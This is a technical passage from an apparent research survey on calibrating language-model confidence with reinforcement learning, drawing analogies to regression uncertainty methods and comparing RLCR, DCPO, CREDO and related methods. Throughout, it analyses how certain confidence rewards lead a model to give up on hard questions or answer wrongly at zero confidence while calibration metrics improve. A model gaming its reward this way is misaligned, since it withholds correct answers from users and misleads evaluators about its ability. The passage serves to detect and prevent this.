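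Inverse-variance weighting uses the same divisor for a given input whatever value occurs, so it leaves the best mean unchanged. GRPO's division resembles this, but its divisor depends on the outcome, which changes the best report. More training can therefore make forecasts worse, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

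## Measurements that hide or reveal these failures

The usual measures of stated confidence are ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. None of them measures how many questions a model gets right, so a model can score better on them after it stops attempting hard questions.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 60 easy questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of 40 hard ones, and it reports these chances as its confidence. On average, it gets 54 + 12 = 66 questions right. If it then starts answering "I don't know" to the hard questions, with a confidence of 0, it gets only 54 right on average. The table also includes a model that instead learns to answer half of the hard questions correctly and reports a confidence of 0.5 for them.

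| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every question | 66% | 0 | 0.138 | 0.82 | 0.522 |
| Gives up on the hard ones | 54% | 0 | 0.054 | 0.93 | 0.486 |
| Improves on the hard ones | 74% | 0 | 0.154 | 0.75 | 0.586 |

ECE is 0 in every row because each stated confidence matches the success rate. The Brier score starts at 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.138, and giving up removes the second term because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no penalty. AUROC rises because the 12 right answers with a confidence of 0.3 disappear and the 40 wrong answers at 0 now rank below every right answer.

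If a model instead gets better at the hard questions, its Brier score and AUROC both get worse, because it is harder to predict whether an answer is right when its chance of being right is 50% than when it is 30%. Anyone who chose among the three models by these measures would pick the one that gave up on the hard questions.

The last column is the average reward under RLCR, which Tan and colleagues also use as a combined measure of accuracy and calibration. It ranks the three models correctly. If the Brier score had twice the weight, giving up would raise the average from 0.384 to 0.432, and a graph of the reward during training would seem to show progress.

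### The same pattern in trained models

Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 on the modified HotpotQA look much like the example:

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 0.535 | 0.506 | 0.65 | −0.227 |
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.53 | −0.128 |
| RLCR | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 | 0.213 |
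| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.89 | 0.168 |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 1 | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.054 |

From RLCR downwards, accuracy falls while ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all improve. The combined measure reveals the drop in accuracy, but it can still mislead in comparisons with the correctness-only model, which is so overconfident that it scores lower than a model with 9.5% accuracy.

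Comparing the trained model with the starting model also hides the failure. After training with the doubled Brier weight, the model was slightly more accurate than before and better on every other measure. The loss of accuracy is visible only in comparison with the two runs that reached about 42% accuracy.

### Likelihood and squared error

In regression, the likelihood can improve while the predictions get worse. Suppose one network is off by 0.1 on every example, while another is off by 0.001 on half of them and by 1 on the rest. If each network's predicted variance equals its squared error on every example, the average Gaussian likelihood loss is −1.80 for the first network and −2.95 for the second. Lower is better, so the second network scores better, but its mean squared error is 50 times as large.

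Seitzer and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained networks to compress and reconstruct small pictures of clothing. The plain likelihood loss gave a higher log-likelihood than β-NLL with β = 0.5 (1,940 against 1,639), but also a larger reconstruction error (0.170 against 0.125). A Student-t version had the highest log-likelihood of the three (2,857) and also the largest error (0.182).

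The average error can also hide a few large errors. A network that is off by 0.01 on 95 examples and by 1 on the other five has a root mean squared error of 0.22, the same as a network that is off by 0.22 on all 100. A histogram of the residuals distinguishes the two. Seitzer and colleagues used one to notice the neglected examples in the object-sliding task.

A long tail of large residuals could also come from noise. One can check by training a network on squared error, and if it predicts the same examples well, they were learnable.

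Another test is to divide each residual by its predicted standard deviation and square the result. On new data, these squares should average about 1, and a much larger average reveals variance collapse. But this test misses neglected examples, because their predicted variance has grown to match their errors.

### A baseline trained only for the prediction

Stirn and colleagues propose a direct test of whether learning a variance has harmed the mean. They remove every part of the network that does not contribute to the mean, then train the rest on squared error from the same initial parameters. This smaller network can represent exactly the same mean predictions as the full one. They call the full network faithful if it is at least as accurate as the smaller one.

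To apply the test, Stirn and colleagues split each dataset into ten parts and trained ten times, holding out a different part each time, so every example received a prediction from a network that had not trained on it. They compared the two networks with a paired t-test, which uses the difference between their squared errors on each example, because both networks tend to have large errors on the same examples.

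The plain likelihood loss was significantly less accurate than the best method on ten of eleven datasets. On at least three of those ten, the gap was about 3% or less, so the size of a difference matters as well as its significance.

The test can detect neglect even if nobody knows which examples are hard. Because it ignores the variances, it can't detect variance collapse, and the faithful training method passes by design even where its error bars are far too narrow. Both networks need the same stopping rule, or a gap between them might come from early stopping, as Jordahn and colleagues suspect of some earlier results.

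Comparing likelihoods with this baseline requires more care because Stirn and colleagues assigned it a variance of 1 everywhere. On the ship-engine data, the plain network had a log-likelihood of 3.23 and the baseline only −1.84, although the plain network's error was more than 20 times as large. A constant variance matched to the baseline's actual errors would have raised its log-likelihood to about 5.

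For a language model, the equivalent baseline is a run that rewards only correctness, with the same starting model, prompt, questions and number of steps. The prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Before any training, Qwen 2.5 answered 28% of the modified HotpotQA questions correctly in one output format and 4% in another.

A large gap in accuracy between the two runs suggests that the model has learned to give up. A small gap may reflect the weaker reward for progress on hard questions, or chance. In regression, both networks can start from the same random seed, so that they differ only in the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it samples itself, so two runs soon train on different responses even from the same start. The comparison also can't show whether the stated confidence is calibrated, which ECE and the Brier score help measure.

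A faulty baseline run can hide a scheme's flaws. Formatting errors limited Qwen 3 to 45% on DeepMath in the baseline run, while the model reached 79% with the logarithmic scheme at a weight of 1. From that comparison alone, the scheme would seem harmless, but it is exploitable in theory and lowered accuracy in other experiments.

### Accuracy by difficulty

Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can rise while a model gives up on hard questions. Suppose the model in the example starts with a 60% success rate on the 60 easier questions and 30% on the 40 hard ones, which makes 48 right answers. Training raises its success rate on the easier questions to 90%, and the model gives up on the hard ones. It now gets 54 right, and only separate figures for each group show that its accuracy on hard questions has fallen to zero.

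How useful it is to split problems by difficulty depends on how accurate the difficulty labels are. The BigMath labels came from the success rates of another model, Llama 3.1. Those rates were below 19% for the hard third of the problems and above 77% for the easy third.

Difficulty labels would fit better if they were based on the success rates of the model being trained, measured before training. The labels and the starting accuracy should then come from separate sets of responses. Otherwise, accuracy on questions that looked hard only because the model was unlucky would seem to improve without any learning.

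Splitting results by difficulty can reveal errors in confidence that cancel out when the results are pooled. After RLCR training on BigMath, Qwen 2.5 had an ECE of only 0.024, but its average confidence was 19 percentage points too high on hard problems and 9 points too low on easy ones. Its AUROC was 0.82 overall and between 0.68 and 0.72 within each difficulty level, so part of the overall figure came from the model's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones.

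Some of the apparent overconfidence on problems labelled hard is unavoidable. The labels contain information about which answers are likely to be wrong, and even a well-calibrated model may not have that information.

Accuracy by difficulty doesn't show why a model fails. It may have given up on purpose, or it may have tried and learned little.

### Refusals and the range of confidence values

Counting refusals helps to separate these explanations. Tan and colleagues gave each question, with the response from Qwen 3 or Gemma 4, to two other language models, which labelled the response as an attempt, a claim that the question was unanswerable, or another kind of refusal.

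Counting refusals misses a model that gives up by writing gibberish or a plausible wrong answer. It can also wrongly suggest a failure. For example, Qwen 3 declined many of the hardest HotpotQA questions after RLCR, but no more often than before training. It therefore helps to check how the correctness-only model does on the questions that the other model declines. If it gets many of them right, the refusals are reducing the number of correct answers.

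Wang and colleagues tracked the number of distinct confidence values a model reports. This count can reveal that a model has become stuck on a few numbers, even if its ECE is perfect. But it doesn't detect giving up. In the 100-question example, the model uses two values before it gives up and two afterwards.

A few stray responses can also inflate the count of distinct values. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and ten other numbers in the rest, it uses eleven values but hardly varies its confidence. The share of responses that use the most common value would show this. AUROC is still needed because confidence can vary widely and still be unrelated to correctness.

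For a mean-variance network, one can measure how much the predicted variances differ across test examples. This would have revealed the problem for the four molecular energies where Jordahn and colleagues found nearly constant variances.

### Repeated training runs

All these comparisons can give the wrong answer if each method is trained only once. On the robot task, Seitzer and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds. The standard deviation of the log-likelihood across seeds was 7.3 with the plain loss and 0.08 with β-NLL at β = 0.5. A run with the plain loss that scored one standard deviation above its average would have reached 26.0 and appeared to beat β-NLL's average of 24.7.

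Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, studied this problem on six regression datasets. For each of nine training-set sizes, from 10 to 2,000 examples, they drew 50 random training sets and trained a small network on each. These are the CRPS results for the plain likelihood loss on data about a robot arm, where lower is better:

| Training examples | Average CRPS | Standard deviation across runs |
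|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Increasing the data from 100 to 500 examples made the results worse and less predictable. At 500, only 14% of single runs came within 10% of the average. On bike-rental data from Seoul, the worst point was 100 examples, where only 5.9% of runs did.

On the robot-arm data, neither picking the best of ten runs by validation performance nor training four times as long fully removed the irregularity. Switching to β-NLL fully removed it on this dataset and two others, which suggests that the likelihood loss contributes to it. Zhan and colleagues changed both the training data and the random seed in each repetition, so their results don't show how much of the variation comes from the seed alone.

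Classifiers trained on four datasets showed no such peaks when measured by Brier score. But those classifiers had no separate uncertainty output, and reinforcement learning adds its own randomness, so the result is only weak evidence that language models avoid them.

Repeated runs reveal unstable training and occasional failures, such as the Qwen 2.5 runs in which the model kept reporting a confidence of about 10 out of 100, but they don't reveal a failure that every run shares. For example, the plain loss failed on the sine wave across ten random seeds, and a reward that favors giving up does so whatever the seed.

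Repeating training runs also takes a lot of computing time for language models. Each of Tan and colleagues' runs with Qwen 2.5 took between 20 hours and three days on part of a high-end graphics processor. For most tests they sampled 16 responses per question, which reduces the noise in measuring one trained model but not the variation between training runs. Repeating only the correctness-only run a few times would give a rough idea of how large a gap in accuracy could arise by chance.

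## Which repairs carry over to language models

A repair for a mean-variance network can change the strength of the mean's gradient, the parameters it updates, or the timing of those updates, without changing which prediction is best. A badly weighted confidence reward is a different problem because it can favour a deliberate error over an honest attempt, and making the reward stronger or weaker doesn't fix that.

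### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Stirn and colleagues' faithful method keeps the variance from influencing the mean. Its closest counterpart for language models is DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last, and each part has its own reward. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A stated confidence c earns −|c − target|, where

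target = λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and group accuracy is the share of right answers among the eight responses to the same question. λ is 0.5 by default. If three of the eight answers are right, the target is 0.69 for those three and 0.19 for the other five.

GRPO computes a separate advantage from each reward. A mask then applies the first advantage only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the second only to the confidence tokens.

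The mask removes the incentive to give up, however heavily the confidence reward is weighted. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still earns a good confidence reward, but that reward reinforces only the stated confidence. The answer becomes less likely because it was wrong. The mask also removes RLCR's bias towards easy questions, since the gain from being right no longer depends on the stated confidence. But if the model stated its confidence before answering, the confidence reward could reinforce a 0 that leads it to give up.

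Using group accuracy is similar to how Detlefsen and colleagues estimate each variance from several similar examples. If the model solves a question half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single outcome and 0.18 for the accuracy of eight responses. But group accuracy alone would teach the model only how often it solves the question, so DCPO combines it with the outcome of each response.

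DCPO's confidence reward has a flaw that separation doesn't fix. The paper's proof that the best confidence is calibrated assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the reward uses the absolute difference between the stated confidence and its target, which is not proper. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With a large group, the targets are 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model maximizes its reward by always stating 0.85. Squaring the difference would make 0.7 the best report. DCPO also divides the confidence rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which can add to the distortion.

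### Does calibration conflict with accuracy?

The paper justifies the separation with a proof that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. For one question, let p be the model's accuracy and C its average confidence. For each response, let R be 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let φ be the stated confidence. The proof assumes that C exceeds p and that right answers tend to have higher confidence.

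It then compares the direction that improves accuracy with the direction that improves calibration, measuring each step by how much it changes the probabilities of the responses. The inner product of the two directions is positive if they agree and negative if they conflict. For the calibration loss (C − p)², the proof gives

−2(C − p) × Cov(R, φ)

where Cov is the covariance. This is negative under the two assumptions. Training can lower average confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer, and those responses are right more often than the others.

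However, the proof treats p in the calibration loss as a constant, although p is the accuracy that training is supposed to raise. When p rises, the gap between C and p also shrinks. Including this effect changes the inner product to

2(C − p) × p(1 − p) × (1 − D)

where D is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. D can't exceed 1, so an overconfident model has no conflict under this loss. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 0.95 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. If training makes right answers more common and raises accuracy by one percentage point, average confidence rises by only 0.1 points. The model becomes more accurate and less overconfident at once.

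RLCR scores each response separately, so its incentives can be checked more directly from its formula. At the same stated confidence c, the Brier term gives a right answer 2c − 1 more than a wrong one. This strengthens the incentive to be right when c is above 0.5 and weakens it when c is below 0.5, though the correctness reward still outweighs the Brier term there. RLCR's incentive to be right is thus weakest when the model states low confidence, which is the opposite of what the proof suggests.

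### What the separation gained

The paper trained Qwen3-8B with several methods and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with one combined reward | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, which was 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence. Its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points higher than RLCR's, but its ECE was only slightly lower. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%), and RLCR reached 48.2%.

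Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model with the same methods, using three random seeds and different test sets. They also tested their own method, CREDO, which obtains confidence in another way:

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Code: accuracy | Code: ECE | Code: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.78 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.75 |
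| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.83 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.82 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.85 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.78 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.93 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.85 |

DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR, but its calibration was worse in both subjects. The absolute-difference reward may partly explain the worse calibration, because it favours confidence values that are too extreme.

DCPO's accuracy lead over RLCR is concentrated on hard problems. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the lead was 1.2 percentage points on MATH-500, where both methods scored above 90%, and 6.0, 9.6 and 5.6 points on three years of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. RLCR's weaker reward for progress on hard questions would produce this pattern even without a conflict between calibration and accuracy in overconfident models, although the high scores on MATH-500 also left little room for a gap.

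A method can also protect accuracy without separation. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) uses a single combined reward for the whole response. The model outputs two confidences, a for its answer and r for its reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty, which is a multiple of (a − r)² for right answers and a multiple of r² for wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5% accuracy with this reward, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for correctness-only training. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 66.1%, 66.0% and 66.6%, so there was little accuracy to recover.

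The RL-ARC reward never favours giving up over an honest attempt, but it isn't proper. If both multiples are 1, a model that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.58 in its answer. RL-ARC still had a lower ECE than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks (0.16 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.17 against 0.22 for Qwen3-8B). A reward that favours caution may partly offset the overconfidence that models show on such tasks.

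### Influence through shared parameters

DCPO can't protect a language model's answers as completely as Stirn and colleagues' method protects the mean. The mask determines which tokens each reward trains, but the same parameters produce all the tokens. An update that makes "0.3" more likely after one answer can change how the model reasons about other questions.

The paper's own tests may show this influence. If the separation were complete, changing the confidence target wouldn't affect accuracy. But when the paper varied λ, accuracy changed too:

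| λ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group accuracy only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Noisier targets may disturb the shared parameters more, but differences of one or two points could also be chance.

In another test, the model was first trained with GRPO and then rewarded only for its Brier score for 80 more steps. Accuracy ended at 56.3%, about four points below GRPO's. The paper attributes this to interference with what the model had already learned. If the Brier reward also reached the reasoning tokens, it would also have given the model an incentive to give up.

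A developer could keep the answering model's parameters fixed and train a separate uncertainty output on its internal features, so that this training cannot affect the answers. As in regression, features trained only for the prediction may lack information that the uncertainty estimate needs.

### Training confidence on fixed answers

Jordahn and colleagues fit the variance to predictions that no longer change. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a language model. The model first answers a question. Training then treats the answer as part of the input and rewards only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, using a clipped logarithmic score.

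This score doesn't reward being right, so it would encourage deliberate errors if it also trained the answers. Here it doesn't train them, although Damani and colleagues include the method among those that could teach a model to answer wrongly with zero confidence. The updates do change parameters that the model uses for later answers, so some drift is possible. When Llama 3 8B was trained this way, its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 63.1% both before and after. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. On four other models, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

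ConfTuner, a method from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, doesn't use reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, the method looks up the probability qᵢ that it would state each whole percentage i from 0 to 100. The loss is the expected Brier score over all these numbers:

Σ qᵢ × (outcome − i/100)²

This loss is lowest when the model always states the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. ConfTuner can compute the gradient for every percentage at once, which removes GRPO's sampling noise. But each percentage's gradient still contains the factor qᵢ, so a percentage the model almost never states gets almost no training signal.

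ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training examples from HotpotQA and four minutes on four graphics processors. Averaged over five datasets, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.277 to 0.108 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.378 to 0.287. ConfTuner also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers. Llama's ratings had an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. This setup fully separates the prediction from the reported uncertainty, because nothing Llama learns can affect GPT-4o's answers.

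The regression repair from Jordahn and colleagues uses held-out data because a network's errors on its training examples are too small to estimate its errors on new ones. A language model may likewise be right more often on questions it was trained on, so a confidence estimator fitted to those questions may give estimates that are too high on others. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* concludes that adding a confidence estimator after training is insufficient, because its estimator had an ECE of 0.271. But that estimator was a small network that received only token probabilities and was trained on questions that GRPO had already used, so the result provides little evidence about a stronger estimator trained on new questions.

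### One model or two?

For a stronger comparison, Damani and colleagues trained one model to answer questions, rewarding only correctness, then trained a second seven-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This classifier had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. On six datasets that neither method had trained on, the classifier's average ECE was 0.24 and RLCR's was 0.21.

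The researchers offer three possible reasons for RLCR's better results on new tasks. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. It also has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, which may make it more robust. And because the same model produces the answer and the confidence, it can use its internal representations of the solution to judge the answer.

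Their other results support the first reason more than the third. When they told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the new datasets, slightly worse than the classifier. They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts correctness from the answering model's last-layer features. The probe should have done well if easy access to those features were the main advantage, but its ECE was 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the new datasets. The features may still contain useful information in a form that a linear probe can't use, as Jordahn and colleagues found for variances.

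Two other studies also compared a separate estimator with confidence that the answering model states itself. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of confidence:

| Study | Trained on | Familiar tasks: separate | Familiar tasks: stated | New tasks: separate | New tasks: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
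| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The first three rows compare a separate estimator with RLCR. The last row compares a probe with Rewarding Doubt and uses medical exam questions as the new task. Separate estimators did better on familiar mathematics problems, but stated confidence did better on new tasks in every row. Its AUROC on those new tasks was still only 0.60 to 0.68.

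Rewarding Doubt suggests that a developer can combine shared representations with separate training signals. It uses one model to answer and to report confidence, but the confidence reward never trains the answers directly. Its advantage on new tasks therefore can't come from training both outputs on a single reward.

### Taking confidence out of the text

CREDO gives a language model a dedicated output for its confidence, like the variance output of a mean-variance network. Fan and colleagues add two special tokens to the vocabulary, H for high and L for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the method reads the probability of each token and computes

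c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

The readout's confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and it doesn't depend on which token the model writes. The method trains it on the squared difference from the average of the outcome and the group accuracy. The gradient of this loss reaches the readout directly. As in DCPO, the answer and the written analysis have separate rewards.

The readout makes it easier for training to move away from a bad starting point. In the earlier example, the model almost always states 0.95 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and the gradient for "0.3" is only about 0.004. A readout with the same average confidence, 0.94, has a gradient of about 0.07 for the difference between the scores of H and L. This gradient also shrinks as c approaches 0 or 1, but the model doesn't have to produce a rare number first.

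Reusing group accuracy pulls the readout for an individual answer toward the model's usual success rate on that question. Suppose that, with eight responses per question, the model solves a question 40% of the time, but one particular answer has an 80% chance of being right. The readout that minimizes the loss for that answer is 0.625, which understates its chance of being right.

Fan and colleagues tested the dedicated output and the direct gradient separately, with one random seed in mathematics:

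| Source of confidence | How it was trained | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and L tokens | Direct gradient (CREDO) | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.93 |
| H and L tokens | Reward only | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.87 |
| Average over possible digits | Direct gradient | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.67 |
| Separate output on a GRPO model | Direct gradient | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.90 |

CREDO needed both parts to work well. The method in the last row most resembles Jordahn and colleagues' variance heads, because confidence plays no role in training the answers. With the same seed, its ECE was lower than RLCR's 0.167 and DCPO's 0.222. On code, its ECE was 0.125, better than DCPO's 0.180 but worse than RLCR's 0.070 and CREDO's 0.052. A simple separate output is therefore competitive on familiar tasks, but Fan and colleagues did not report its results on new ones.

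CREDO transferred fairly well. After training on mathematics, it had an ECE of 0.138 on code, compared with 0.228 for RLCR. After training on code, it had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

When a model writes its confidence as a number, averaging over the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, gives some of the benefit without retraining. In mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 for GRPO and from 0.83 to 0.85 for RLCR. ECE hardly changed, so averaging improves the ranking of answers more than the overall level of confidence.

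Readouts also require access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The software around the model then has to turn the readout into a number that users can see.

### Weights, limits and scores

β-NLL strengthens the training signal on examples with a high predicted variance. Under RLCR, a larger correctness reward has a similar effect, because it reduces the difference between the rewards for progress on easy and hard questions. The two settings carry different risks, however. The best mean is the same for every β, but the weight on correctness can change which answer earns the most.

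A closer copy of β-NLL would multiply the training signal for each answer by a positive factor based on its stated confidence. Under RLCR, dividing by 2c would make the reward gap between right and wrong answers the same at every stated confidence c. But this scaling can't repair an unsafe reward. If the Brier score has twice the weight of correctness, a right answer at a confidence of 0.1 gets a reward of −0.62 and a wrong one gets −0.02. Multiplying both by the same positive number still leaves the wrong answer with the higher reward.

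CREDO gives more training weight to responses whose outcome differs from the stated confidence, such as a right answer at 0.1 or a wrong one at 0.9. Inverse-variance weighting does nearly the opposite when it gives less weight to a surprising error with a high predicted variance. CREDO's weights average 1 for each question before clipping, so they redistribute weight among responses to the same question but hardly at all between questions.

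Removing these weights lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code. Each comparison used only one seed. Changing the strength of the calibration loss from 0.03 to 0.01 or 0.05 reduced mathematics accuracy by about as much, to 71.5% and 70.8% respectively, so it is hard to tell how much of CREDO's accuracy comes from the weighting.

Limits on extreme values carry over more directly. A floor on the predicted variance limits how far the Gaussian likelihood loss can fall, much as clipping the confidence limits the logarithmic penalty. In regression, a floor that is too high makes some error bars too wide, but the true mean is still the best prediction. When the reward also trains the answers, the clipping level helps determine how much weight the logarithmic score can safely be given. Rewarding Doubt avoids this constraint by treating the answers as fixed,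 so it needs clipping only because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The CRPS is closely related to the Brier score. A temperature forecast implies a probability that the temperature will stay below 15 °C, another for 16 °C, and so on. The CRPS is the Brier score of these probabilities, integrated over all thresholds.

For a perfectly calibrated Gaussian forecast of temperature, the expected CRPS is about 0.56 times the standard deviation, so a lower score means a more precise forecast. But a low Brier score doesn't mean a better answer, because a calibrated model scores just as low when its answer is certain to be wrong as when it is certain to be right.

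### The condition that regression repairs don't supply

None of the regression repairs ensures that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Regression doesn't need this condition, because the network can't change its target. DCPO doesn't need a combined reward that meets it, because it trains the answer on correctness alone. Rewarding Doubt and ConfTuner don't need one either, because they don't train the answer. If a developer trains the answer on a score that includes confidence, that score must be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

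| Regression repair | Nearest counterpart | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful method | DCPO's separate rewards and mask | Confidence reward no longer acts directly on the answer | Exact protection of the prediction, because parameters are shared |
| Variance fitted to fixed predictions | Rewarding Doubt, ConfTuner, separate classifiers | No incentive to give up | Held-out data, unless the developer sets some aside |
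| Several similar examples for each variance | Group accuracy as a target | A less noisy target | Information about whether the current answer is right |
| Dedicated variance output (part of the original design) | CREDO's two-token readout | An exact gradient for the uncertainty | Use without access to token probabilities |
| Mean trained first | CalibSFT, which trains confidence first | A better starting point for joint training | Protection once joint training begins |
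| β-NLL | Larger correctness reward | More even training on easy and hard examples | A best prediction that is the same at every setting |
| Floor on the variance | Clipped confidence | A limit on extreme scores | Safety at any weight, if the reward also trains the answer |
| CRPS | Brier score | A milder penalty for overconfidence | A guarantee that more predictable means better |
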